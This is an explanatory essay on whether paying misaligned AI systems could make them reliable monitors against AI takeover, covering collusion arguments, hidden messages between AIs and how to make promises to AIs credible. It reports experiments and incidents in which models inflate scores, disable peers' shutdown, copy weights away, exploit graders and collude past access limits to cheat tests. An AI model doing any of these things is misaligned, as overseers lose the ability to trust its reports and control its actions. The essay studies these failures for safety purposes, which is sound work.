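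For a monitor that doesn't care which AI rules, T is zero and the rival's reward is its only reason to defect. If humans and the rival AIs offer equally attractive and believable rewards, the monitor sides with whichever is more likely to be able to pay. When d is 0.05, its probability of being paid is 0.85 if it stays loyal and 0.2 if it defects, so it has a strong reason to stay loyal. When d is 0.4, the probability of being paid for defecting rises to 0.55, because the monitor's own power makes the rival more likely to be able to pay.

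The memo predicts some bidding, with two limits. If the AI can change the outcome by only one percentage point, neither side will offer it more than 1% of the future. And if it asks for too much, the humans and the rival can bargain with each other instead. The memo leaves open where the bidding would settle. Forethought argues that for risk-averse AIs, a larger offer can't make up for a less believable one. Its example AI would take a 51% chance of $394 from its employer over a 50% chance of the whole universe from an outsider. That protects the employer only while the AI trusts it more than the outsider. Whether misaligned AIs could make believable offers to one another is a separate question.

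### Why a more useful defender is more dangerous

The memo notes in passing that making an AI less able to affect the outcome lowers d but also lowers the benefit humans get from its cooperation. This is the central difficulty with a paid defender. Suppose humans would have a 60% chance of keeping control without a defender, 85% with a loyal one and 45% with a disloyal one. Then d is 40 points, of which 15 are harm the defender could do with its access and 25 are help it would withhold. If humans removed every means of doing harm, d would still be 25 points, and they could lower it further only by giving up some of the help.

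With these figures, hiring the defender improves the humans' chances only if it is more than 37.5% likely to be loyal, before counting its pay. If the employer could limit the job so that a disloyal defender left the chance at 60%, it would be worth hiring at almost any level of doubt about its loyalty. A job limited to reporting comes closest to this, provided that people check the reports. If people have come to rely on a monitor, a disloyal one can leave them worse off than if they had never hired it, and a disloyal active defender can turn its weapons on them.

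A defender with linear preferences must be paid more as the danger rises. A satiable one costs about the same in either job until distrust or a high d pushes the required pay past its satiation point, after which extra pay achieves little. An employer would therefore want to give the most powerful jobs only to satiable AIs. But an AI with unlimited ambitions would have a strong incentive to claim modest ones, and experiments with small rewards would not reveal the deception.

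Dividing the work among several defenders reduces what each can do. Suppose eight monitors, each with a d of 5 points, replace one with a d of 40, and each thinks the promise has a 25% chance of being kept. If their preferences are satiable, all eight stay loyal, whereas the single monitor would have defected. But if their preferences are linear and they share the same goals, each wants payment worth about 24% of a takeover, and the total is still 188%. Dividing the work also fails if the monitors act together. According to the memo, an AI may regard its own choice as tied to the choices of similar AIs, as copies of one model well might. Each copy would then reason as if its decision determined what all eight do, and d would be back at 40 points.

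Another suggestion in the memo would lower the AI's estimate of d without reducing its access. Developers would tell the AI that, once the danger has passed, they will simulate the moment of its decision many times and pay it each time it cooperates. If there were nine simulations and the AI thought it was equally likely to be in any of them or in the real situation, it would see only a one-in-ten chance that its defection mattered, and would reduce a d of 40 points to 4. The memo concedes that misaligned AIs could promise simulations too, in which case humans would only be matching the rival's offer.

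## Whether AI systems report on one another or join forces

A rival AI's offer can tempt a paid defender only if the defender expects the rival to keep its word. Those who think payment is hopeless expect misaligned AIs to trust one another more readily than they trust humans. The case for payment is that AIs of about human ability might trust humans more. Nobody has observed two misaligned AIs considering such offers, but several experiments and one serious security breach show what current systems do when they find another AI cheating, or when doing their own work honestly would get another AI shut down.

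### The argument that AIs would collude

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares misaligned AIs to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children. At first the sociopaths belong to warring factions, which helps the children. The children also own a chest of treasure, which they use to reward anyone who informs on a plot. The children probably lose power once the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest, because a plotter can then hope for a share of all the treasure instead of a reward for informing.

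In the example, payment could still work until that day. In the loyalty condition, P is the chance that the children stay in control. The informer's estimate of P falls as the sociopaths grow stronger, so anything the children promise to pay later becomes worth less to the informer.

*If Anyone Builds It* also argues that AIs will search hardest for ways to collude when their help matters most. Suppose developers persuade misaligned AIs to help them build an aligned superintelligence. If the project succeeds, those AIs will get only a small share of the universe's resources and will never have another chance to take the rest. An AI that monitored the project would be helping to bring about that outcome for itself. How much it would mind depends on the size of its share, though. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AIs enough that one with satiable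 preferences would have little to regret.

The argument also needs an account of how the sociopaths come to trust each other, since they begin as enemies. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives one based on several premises, which require different levels of ability.

The essay argues that in any situation, an agent with given goals has a best action available, so AIs that get better at choosing should come to choose by similar methods, whatever their goals are. A superintelligent AI could then predict another by examining its own reasoning. If it concluded that the best policy was to ally against humans and share the gains honestly, it would know without any communication that the others had reached the same conclusion. A secret plan to cheat the others would fail because each AI would expect the rest to have the same plan, and all of them would lose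 the alliance.

The compensation memo replies that an AI of human ability could not make this kind of deal with the partner it would most need, a more capable AI that might take power later. It can at least observe humans, but it does not know which future AI would be its partner, how developers will train that AI or how greater intelligence will affect that AI's decisions. The memo adds that fewer than 1% of the most productive people accept the decision theory behind these silent deals, and predicts that developers could keep human-level AIs from learning about it. That prediction looks weak, since companies train their models on vast amounts of public writing and the theory's advocates publish their work. But even an AI that knows the theory can't use it without accurately predicting a particular partner.

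The essay also assumes that superintelligent AIs could inspect one another's code, and that they would solve the alignment problem for themselves and so could write down their own values exactly. Several of them could then build a joint successor whose values were a weighted mixture of theirs, check that it really had those values, and hand over all their resources to it. The successor would divide the gains and keep the peace. Humans could not join this agreement because they could not check whether an AI held their values. If they could, they would not need to play AIs off against each other.

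Each AI might try to tilt the joint successor towards its own goals while building it. The essay expects them to manage this as humans sometimes manage treaties, perhaps with cryptographic guarantees. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* accepts that advanced AIs may find new ways to bind themselves, such as changing their own source code. But the premise applies only to AIs that have already solved alignment. An AI that has not solved it has no better reason than its developers do to trust what it helps to build.

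AIs under supervision might also conspire by hiding messages in their ordinary work, through slight changes of phrasing or odd habits in their code. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that modern AIs can already send each other secret messages, even when trained separately. Paying an AI monitor to expose the messages may not help. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* asks how developers would ensure that the first message the monitor decodes isn't a convincing argument for changing sides.

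The memo replies, with some force, that an AI that could not trust a human promise should find it even harder to trust another AI. People who say that AIs will coordinate easily often also say that AIs could never trust such a promise. Yet humans can make their offer openly, explain it at length and build a public record of keeping their promises, while AIs could exchange only hidden, fragmentary messages. An AI might also suspect that its developers had planted such a message as a test.

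The essay argues that all these methods are extreme forms of an ordinary pattern, in which powerful parties talk to each other more often and more precisely than they talk to the weak. In its main story, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to profit from the rivalry between two industrial nations that want to colonise the territory. He offers to guide one of them to resources and lead the other into a trap. The two nations hate each other much more than they dislike the tribe, and the offer is reasonable. But they meet each other constantly and him only now and then. His chosen partner hints at the offer to score points in those meetings, and the other nation grows suspicious and eventually makes a counter-offer that the tribe could never match.

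Fast communication helps two parties agree on terms, but it does not make either of them keep to those terms. The colonisers are established states that sign treaties and expect to deal with each other for years. Two AIs inside one company's data centre have nothing comparable unless they already have the methods of making agreements binding that the essay attributes to superintelligence. Humans also move first, since they decide which AIs exist and under what conditions they work. The essay acknowledges this advantage when it sets out the view it opposes, but says it would not last.

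Another reason to doubt a rival's promise is that, according to the memo, AIs that had just seized power might place no value on keeping promises or paying for past help, and might want every resource for themselves. An AI that does not exist yet also gains nothing by committing in advance, because it cannot show its promise to anyone. Humans have a reason to commit now, because a believable promise may change how today's AIs behave.

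A commenter on the essay suggested that AIs would form two camps. Those that partly shared human values would unite around those values, and the rest would ally out of necessity, as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War, though the commenter thought those two would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. This suggests that an AI that partly shares human values would be a more promising recruit than a thoroughly misaligned one. The memo describes a similar case, an AI that would mostly prefer humans to win but might accept a reward from other AIs if humans offered none.

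### The disputed middle ground

The two sides are closer on superhuman AIs than they first appear. The essay is about systems that will soon become superintelligent. The memo accepts that two AIs well above human level might well find it easier to deal with each other than with humans if they could seize power together. Each might understand how the other decides, they could talk in secret, and an alliance between the two cleverest parties not yet in control would be an obvious one. The memo does not estimate how far above human level AIs would have to be for this to become a serious danger.

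It is optimistic about AIs of roughly human ability, at a stage when all existing AIs together could not overpower humanity. Such an AI must choose between humans who have made it an offer and an unknown successor that has not. *If Anyone Builds It* says collusion is likely once AIs are "smart enough to matter", which leaves little or no room for such a stage. It also argues that no choice of monitor is safe, because a monitor must be clever enough to see through the other AI's tricks but too limited to betray the people who rely on it.

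Neither side says much about two AIs of ordinary ability working side by side today. They could not divide the universe between them, so the memo's bargaining analysis hardly applies. But they could still cover for each other in small ways, which would be enough to make a monitor useless. There is some evidence from current systems about whether they do.

### Models that shield other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave leading models routine office work that would lead to another model's shutdown if they did it honestly. Each model worked for a fictional company called OpenBrain and could read files, change settings and move data. No instruction told it to protect its colleague. It learned from company files or from its own stored memory how the two had got on in the past. The colleague had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 if they had cooperated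 well, 5.2 if their record was mixed and 2.1 if the colleague had been uncooperative. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the six tasks in detail:

| Task | What honest work required | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the colleague's financial results after a loss-making year | Give the lowest grade, which triggers shutdown | Raise the grade |
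| Score 20 of the colleague's answers | Report a score below the threshold for survival | Inflate the score |
| Do the same with access to the shutdown settings | Leave the settings alone | Switch off the shutdown mechanism |
| Do the same, then carry out the shutdown | Behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching | Protect the colleague more often when unwatched |
| Move recent files off a server before it closes | Leave behind the colleague's weights, which are too old to qualify | Copy the weights to another server |
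| Delete files from the same server | Let the colleague's weights go | Save the weights elsewhere |

The first two tasks resemble a paid monitor's job, because the employer depends on the report to decide what happens to the other system.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that seven models protected their AI colleagues to a significant degree: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Google's models had the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a friendly colleague's shutdown in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a colleague's weights to safety in up to 97%. The models also protected uncooperative colleagues, though less than friendly ones. A colleague's presence also affected how the models treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time on average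 when it knew of a colleague, and 1% when it did not.

Claude Haiku 4.5 instead often refused the task, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that its colleague deserved an appeal. Such a refusal is inconvenient, but the employer knows that it has no report, whereas an inflated score looks like a deserved one. Some models also wrote their reasons on a scratchpad that they believed nobody would read, and Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh accurate scoring against protecting its partner.

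The study appeared as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, in a version that added Claude Opus 4.5 as an eighth model. According to AnIntent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, some critics suspect that the models recognised a simulation and played along. Yujin Potter replied that the team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation". The team's paper lists role-playing and imitation of the training data among the possible causes.

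The wording of the prompts might also matter. Kahn describes a March 2026 Google DeepMind study of earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves. When the researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal, the scheming almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation work, said that her prompts contained no such language. The prompts did tell the models to plan carefully, because they would have no chance to ask questions, and that they needed no permission. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* includes a variant without this passage. Another variant replaces the colleague's weights with a customer database, to separate concern for the colleague from reluctance to lose valuable files.

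The original tasks gave both agents the same family name, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2. This detail matters most for the argument about collusion, because a model that protects another that appears to be from its own family might still report one from a different family. The follow-up therefore also pairs models from different families. If models protect each other as strongly across families, making a company's models differ from one another will do less to prevent collusion than advocates of that approach hope.

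*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, also found that in most tasks models gave more protection to colleagues that had cooperated with them. It used 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship, which was enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it re-ran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged set-up. Google may have altered the model behind the service, in which case the 99.7% figure describes a system that no longer exists.

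Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective of its colleagues but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to be less protective, though the decline was uneven. In 99% of the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning contained both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its orders and a justification for going ahead, so this model, at least, was not simply confused about its instructions.

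The replication's most useful test replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human received about as much protection as the AI had. This counts against reading the behaviour as solidarity among machines, and so as an early form of the alliance that the collusion argument predicts. Models may just be reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI.

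An employer would still receive a false report. The reluctance grows with good past relations, so the monitor most likely to shield a system may be the one that has worked with it longest and most smoothly. The second system in this report's opening case would be in that position, since it had exchanged thousands of messages with the suspected saboteur. But the models in these tests had nothing to gain from an honest report, so the results don't show whether a payment would have outweighed their reluctance.

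### Unpaid informers in a swarm

In another experiment, many agents did inform on others without any offer of payment. Google DeepMind had 100 agents, all running its Gemini 3.1 Pro model, try to prove 71 formal mathematical conjectures. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt to get round the checks would earn no credit.

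The swarm honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The agent's false proofs entered the shared library like any others, where agents looking for good techniques found them, and the method spread. Within another 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

The researchers sorted the agents by how they responded:

| Group | Share of agents | Conduct |
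|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated or refused, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected or raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

Nearly two-thirds of the agents that knew about the exploit opposed it. One examined the library, privately told three other agents that the proofs were worthless, and stopped work until somebody restored the rules. Another confirmed the flaw, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the pattern recurred in independent runs.

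The result is evidence against the idea that copies of one model will always side with each other. All 100 agents ran on the same model, yet some cheated and others denounced them. It is weaker evidence about a conspiracy to take over, because the informers had reasons to inform that conspirators would lack. Their instructions supported them, and the cheating hurt them. Each problem closed permanently once somebody had an accepted proof, so honest agents lost problems they were still working on to the cheats. Members of a successful plot would share in the gains, and would lose them by informing.

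None of the complaints stopped the cheating. The agents sent their reports to a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers, but nobody was reading it during the run. They also could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish the agent that had submitted it. The lack of any response may have made things worse. One convert saw other agents cheat without consequences and decided that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". *If Anyone Builds It* asks what developers would do if they caught an AI cheating. In this case, agents reported the cheating, but nobody had prepared a response.

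The researchers want shared systems like this one to have graduated penalties and ways of settling disputes, both drawn from Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage common resources. They also want to keep the agents' communication open to inspection. The library and the messages spread the exploit, but honest agents also used them to discover it and warn one another. The Next Web concludes that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating.

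However, an employer should be careful about what it infers from a report. Several agents that had joined in the cheating also submitted technical accounts of the flaw and suggested repairs. These reports were useful but did not show that the agents were loyal. One whistleblower guessed that the organisers had planted the problems to test for cheating, so some of the good conduct may have occurred because agents suspected they were being tested.

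### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents worked together. Two of the investigators came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third from Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board between July 7 and 13. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

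SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that 700 agents worked together on the attack and that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 500 agents therefore used the board without joining the attack, but they did not necessarily object to it. Some may never have come across the plan or had a chance to help.

At least one agent refused to take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes its reasoning, in which it concluded that another agent was probably behind harmful uploads to Hugging Face and called them malicious. A developer needs more than refusal from a defender, because an agent that quietly withdraws does nothing to stop the others. If any agent tried to raise the alarm, it did not prevent the attack. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, four days after Hugging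 Face had disclosed the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that people had missed other signals too.

The incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes without any of the sophisticated methods in the collusion argument, such as inspecting one another's code or striking silent bargains. These agents had the same kind of task and a place to write messages. In an earlier case in mid-June, according to Clark, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left some 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, although they were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. They used the posts to ask each other for answers and share ways round their restrictions.

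But the agents were closely related, and their goals hardly conflicted. Only two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and both came from the same developer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the research model, a prototype never meant for release, as the main driver. Axios reports that OpenAI also found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. Any habit that a model learns in training will appear in all its copies. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misaligned behaviour may be dangerously correlated across copies of a model, and that tests of single agents may be a poor guide to how a group behaves. An employer therefore faces the problem described earlier, in which eight monitors act as one.

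The agents' aim was also narrower than seizing power. OpenAI says they were trying to complete their tests. Each agent could benefit immediately from the others' discoveries, so cooperation required very little trust. An AI that betrays its employer in the hope of a reward after a takeover would need much more trust.

Outsiders have only a limited view of these events. The three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report says so. One reader of the report still objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

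### Offers of real money

Payment played no part in any of these cases. The few trials that have offered AI systems a real reward concerned the system's own conduct. In May 2025, a small team of researchers began one such trial, a bounty for self-reported misalignment with a prize pool of $100. They asked each model whether it was misaligned, what evidence it could give and how it would like to spend its share. Evidence of scheming would earn more than evidence of familiar faults. Each model had five attempts.

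Most models described themselves as aligned. Gemini 2.0 Flash confessed once, to producing biased content when prompted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confessed in all five attempts. Among other faults, Gemini 2.5 Pro admitted to making things up, and it suggested that wanting the bounty was itself a mild form of scheming. The researchers judged these problems real but minor and paid out by running the social bias tests that Gemini 2.0 Flash had requested and making the donation to alignment research that Gemini 2.5 Pro had requested.

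Later rounds produced fewer reports of problems. In July, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reported one. In December, the researchers made the offer to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all ten called themselves aligned in every attempt.

The lack of serious confessions has at least two explanations. The models may have had nothing serious to report, or a scheming model may have decided that a share of $100 was not worth exposing itself for. The researchers cannot tell which from this trial, and they learned little new from the confessions they did get. Another problem, which Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out in its answer, is that the offer gave it a reason to invent misalignment for the money.

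The other trial, Greenblatt and Fish's offer to Claude 3 Opus, also paid only for candour about the model itself.

Results about confession may not carry over to informing, because an AI that confesses puts its own future at risk, whereas an informer puts another's at risk and may even get rid of a competitor. A model might therefore inform on another for a small reward even if no reward would get it to confess. The whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's swarm asked for nothing. But the peer-preservation results suggest that a model might refuse to inform on another even for a large reward.

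A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could reuse the tasks in which an honest report leads to another model's shutdown, and offer some of the models a real donation for an accurate report. They could pair each model with models from its own family and from others, and vary the size of the donation. Some of the models under review would have to deserve a good score, because a model that is paid for every accusation has an incentive to invent one, as Claude Sonnet 4 noticed about the bounty.

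## What to pay for, and why an AI would believe the promise

Besides the amount, an employer offering to pay an AI defender must decide what earns the money, who judges whether the AI has earned it, and when to pay. These terms affect how honest the AI's reports will be and whether it expects to be paid.

### Four ways to pay for one report

In the earlier example, a company's safety experiments keep failing, and its second AI system knows that the first has been sabotaging the code. Finnveden describes four ways to pay an AI for help, and the second system would fare differently under each.

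The company could pay for labour, at a fixed rate for the time the system spends reviewing code. The system would then earn as much for a minute of saying nothing as for a minute spent writing a report. Finnveden, who values information above routine work, considers this the worst of the four options.

The company could pay for results by giving the system a fixed share of the value of its report, but it is hard to decide what to compare the report with. Suppose the sabotage would have cost the company $40 million if nobody had stopped it, and the engineers had a 75% chance of finding it by themselves. The report then saved $10 million on average, and a 10% share is $1 million. But if the second system would otherwise have helped to hide the sabotage, leaving the engineers no chance of finding it, the report saved the full $40 million and the share is $4 million. Under the second comparison,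 the system earns $3 million more because it could have behaved worse.

Negotiating a price avoids the calculation. The company and the second system agree on terms before the system reveals what it knows. Finnveden prefers this method where possible, and wants companies to honour whatever they promise in such conversations. However, the system has to start by admitting that it knows something worth buying. From that admission alone, the engineers know to search the first system's code, and they have reason to suspect that the second system has kept quiet for months. The company therefore also needs a standing rule for AIs that disclose what they know before bargaining.

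One such rule is to pay enough that the AI does not regret helping. If an AI reports another system and the company withdraws both, the AI that made the report loses whatever it hoped to do with its remaining time in use. The company would make up that loss and add a margin, because the AI could not be sure of payment when it made the report. Finnveden would limit this to cases in which the AI reasonably believed its help was worth that much to the company.

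The drawback is that the payment depends on what the AI wants. An AI that would destroy humanity to make paperclips gives up more by cooperating, and so receives more, than one that wants staples but has scruples about harming people. At worst, an AI might make its preferences more aggressive to increase its payment, though Finnveden expects later investigators to be able to detect this.

A company could combine these methods by negotiating when it can and applying the no-regret rule when an AI volunteers information. It could also pay according to the strength of the evidence. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay about early schemers said that an AI should get something for admitting misalignment and more for proof that would convince a sceptic. The same scale would suit informers, who would get something for reporting that another system is sabotaging the company and much more for identifying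 the line of code that does the damage.

### What is known of rewards for human informers

Governments already pay people to report wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty their information leads to. Its programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 human whistleblowers from cases between 1978 and 2020 to advise on a similar office for AI.

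At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, but only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, is the only one who may have acted for money alone. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anybody would act on what they said.

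These figures are weak evidence about what makes people speak up, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, nearly all of whom succeeded, and had no comparable sample of people who stayed silent. Beri and Baker also cite better evidence for rewards, a review of experiments which found that money makes people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments conflict on whether money also weakens moral motives.

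Some of this probably applies to AI informers. An AI may expect retaliation through retraining or shutdown, and it may doubt that anybody is listening, as nobody was in Google DeepMind's swarm. Half of the human whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation or to its management, but at least 83% eventually went to an outside party. An AI has no outside party to approach unless its employer provides one.

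The moral motive is the least certain to carry over from humans to AIs. An AI with some scruples might inform without pay, as many of the swarm's agents did, and an offer of money could make it less willing. Only payment would motivate a thoroughly misaligned AI, and the human sample contains at most one person like that.

### False reports and manufactured threats

Paying for accusations makes false ones profitable. Suppose a company pays $1,000 for each report it accepts, and a false report has a 5% chance of fooling it. An AI that risks nothing by lying gains an average of $50 per false report, and it can write thousands. To make lying unprofitable, the company would have to take back more than about $53 for each false report it caught. A far harsher penalty would also silence an AI with good grounds for suspicion but no proof.

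Human programmes receive many useless reports and still work. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. If false tips often succeed, companies expect to be fined whether or not they obey the law, so they have less reason to obey it. An AI that could lose its place to a false accusation would likewise have less reason to work honestly.

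But somebody has to sort the true reports from the false. Critics say the SEC is badly understaffed for this, with a team of 30 to 50 people. An AI company uses AI monitors because its people cannot check everything, so it would probably have to use other AIs for much of the sorting, and it may not trust those either.

Informers can also create the offences they report. Beri and Baker recommend that a reward be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise the informer and the offender could break the law together, pay the penalty and split what was left of the reward. This safeguard may fail when both are copies of one model. One copy could plant a bug and another could report it, with the reward going to a cause they share. The company would shut down the first copy, but the pair would lose nothing if neither copy cares about its own survival.

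An employer could restore the safeguard by taking the reward from money set aside for the offender. If the informer received 10–30% of what the offender forfeited, two copies with the same goal would together lose the remaining 70–90%. This only works once the offender has savings to lose. The employer would also need a record of the messages between the two, since an informer might persuade another AI to misbehave and then report it for the reward.

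Paying for confessions carries a similar risk. A reader of Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs compared it to rewarding people for leaving the Communist Party, which would give people a reason to join. The reply was that developers would pay first. They would give the AI, say, $1,000 to spend as it liked, and learn what it wanted from how it spent the money. Similarly, an employee who claims to care only about the company could prove it, if given $10 million with no conditions, by handing the money back and working as hard as before.

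The reply removes an AI's reason to invent a confession, at least if the AI believes the money is really its own. An AI that suspects a test could return the money and keep scheming. The method is also little use for buying reports about other AIs, because the company needs to know what a system has observed, and how the system spends a gift shows only its preferences.

A defender may also come to depend on the threat. A monitor paid for each act of sabotage it reports would lose its income if sabotage stopped. It might report every bug that another system planted but keep quiet about the fault in training that leads such systems to plant them. Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may need smaller rewards than other informers, or none, because finding wrongdoing is already their job. It is also a monitor's job, so it makes more sense to pay bounties to AIs that come across misconduct during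 other work, and to pay monitors according to how little sabotage gets past them, although nobody can measure that at the time.

### Paying later

If an AI monitor approves 10,000 changes to the code and objects to none, the company cannot tell whether all the changes were harmless or the monitor let sabotage pass. Under deferred adjudication, the company decides later, with better tools, whether the AI kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research expects developers to eventually have much more capable models that they trust, and tools that show directly what an old model was trying to do. Investigators could then establish whether the monitor let sabotage pass or held back useful ideas. For this to work, the company must keep the monitor's weights and the records of its conversations and actions.

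Until then the money would sit in escrow, held by a third party that releases it when the conditions are met. Under Redwood Research's plan, the AI could spend part of its pay as soon as the company had partly confirmed its cooperation. The rest would stay invested until society had come safely through the transition to advanced AI.

An AI that cares mainly about the near future will not accept such terms. Suppose $1 million in escrow grows by 5% a year for 20 years, to about $2.65 million. An AI that would give up $1 today only if it received $1.30 a year later would value that payment at about $14,000 today.

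Escrow gives a more patient AI a stake in humans staying in control. A monitor that receives and spends its wages every week would lose only its future pay in a takeover, but one with most of its wages in escrow would probably also lose what it has already earned. It would lose that money even if it had no part in the takeover, so it has a reason to report dangers nobody asked it to look for. It also has less reason to let a threat grow, although it might still benefit from a steady supply of minor sabotage.

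Deferred payment lets an employer keep its money if a monitor misbehaves, but it does less to protect the employer from the harm. If a company releases a dangerous model because a monitor lied about it, withholding the monitor's pay ten years later won't repair the damage, and the company may no longer exist. The threat of losing the pay has to deter the monitor from lying in the first place. A monitor that knows AI research well may have a fair idea of which misconduct investigators will never be able to prove, which would weaken that threat.

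The employer could rely less on such promises by shortening the job. It could pay an AI for a month of honest work, train another model to imitate that work, and then retire the first AI. The first AI would presumably charge more if it knew it was training its replacement.

### Why commitment is the central problem

The longer the employer waits to pay, the more the AI has to take on trust. To explain why that could prevent a deal, Redwood Research turns to the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states fight costly wars when a settlement would leave both sides better off. He identified three causes, and each has a counterpart in deals with AIs:

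| Cause | Between states | Between a company and an AI informer |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Each side knows its own strength and gains by misrepresenting it | The AI knows what it could reveal, but revealing it weakens its position |
| Indivisible issues | Both want something that neither will share, such as Jerusalem | The AI wants something that people won't grant even in part |
| Commitment | Neither can be sure that the other will keep to the settlement | The company may take the information and never pay |

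Like Fearon, Redwood Research thinks that truly indivisible issues are rare. Both sides would do better to settle such an issue with a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a conflict would.

Private information is partly a commitment problem, a point Redwood Research takes from another political scientist, Robert Powell. If a company could bind itself not to exploit what it learned while bargaining, the AI could speak freely. A company might also reduce the danger by asking every model, aligned or not, to bargain as if it were misaligned, so that a model's willingness to discuss terms would not reveal whether it was misaligned. But the AI would have to believe that assurance too. Commitment is therefore the main obstacle, and an AI has several reasons to doubt a human promise.

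An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot hold property in its own name or sue a company that refuses to pay it, as a human informer could. Even if the company put money in a bank account and gave the AI the password, somebody could take the money back. People tend to defend each other's property partly because they fear theirs will be taken next, and they may not feel that fear when the owner is a machine.

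The AI may also forget the deal, because by default it remembers nothing after a negotiation, while the company still knows what the AI let slip. The company could hold the same conversation a thousand times with different offers, find the lowest offer that gets the AI to talk, and erase every conversation in which the company promised more.

The AI can't trust its own evidence either. Developers decide what it reads, and they routinely test models on invented situations. They can also plant false beliefs in a model by training it on tens of thousands of made-up documents, and this method seems to work at least as well on larger models. A contract, a bank statement and a video of the signing might all be part of a test.

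One reply to this last problem is that if developers can deceive an AI completely, they can probably control it without a deal, and if they can't, it should be able to recognise an honest offer. But Redwood Research warns that developers might deceive an early AI well enough to discourage it from rebelling, yet not well enough to get honest work from it or to stop its successor. Their habit of lying could then make later AIs harder to control.

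Still, the AI needs only reasonable odds that this particular offer is real. It can disregard the possibility that everything it perceives is false, because nothing it did would help in that case. An AI that does AI research would have some idea of how hard the evidence would be to forge, and could test its estimate by trying to plant false beliefs in a copy of itself. If paying the AI would cost the company less than forging convincing evidence, the company has little reason to forge it. Very large promises are therefore suspect, because faking a billion-dollar payment may be cheaper than making one.

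The employer can't be sure the AI will keep the deal either, because one copy of a model may accept a deal that other copies ignore. This hardly matters for a report, which one copy can deliver in one conversation, but monitoring may require thousands of copies to keep the deal for months. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy knows about it.

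### Making the promise easier to believe

Redwood Research wants a foundation to hold an AI's money. Its trustees would spend the money to further that AI's interests, as long as this was legal and didn't endanger people. The AI would then rely mainly on trustees, who gain nothing by keeping the money from it, and less on the company, which would gain. But the law was not written for AI beneficiaries, so Redwood Research would also choose trustees who care about the task and look for a country whose courts would act if they betrayed it. The foundation could not protect an AI from every kind of bad faith, because it would depend on the company for the old model's weights and the records of what the model did.

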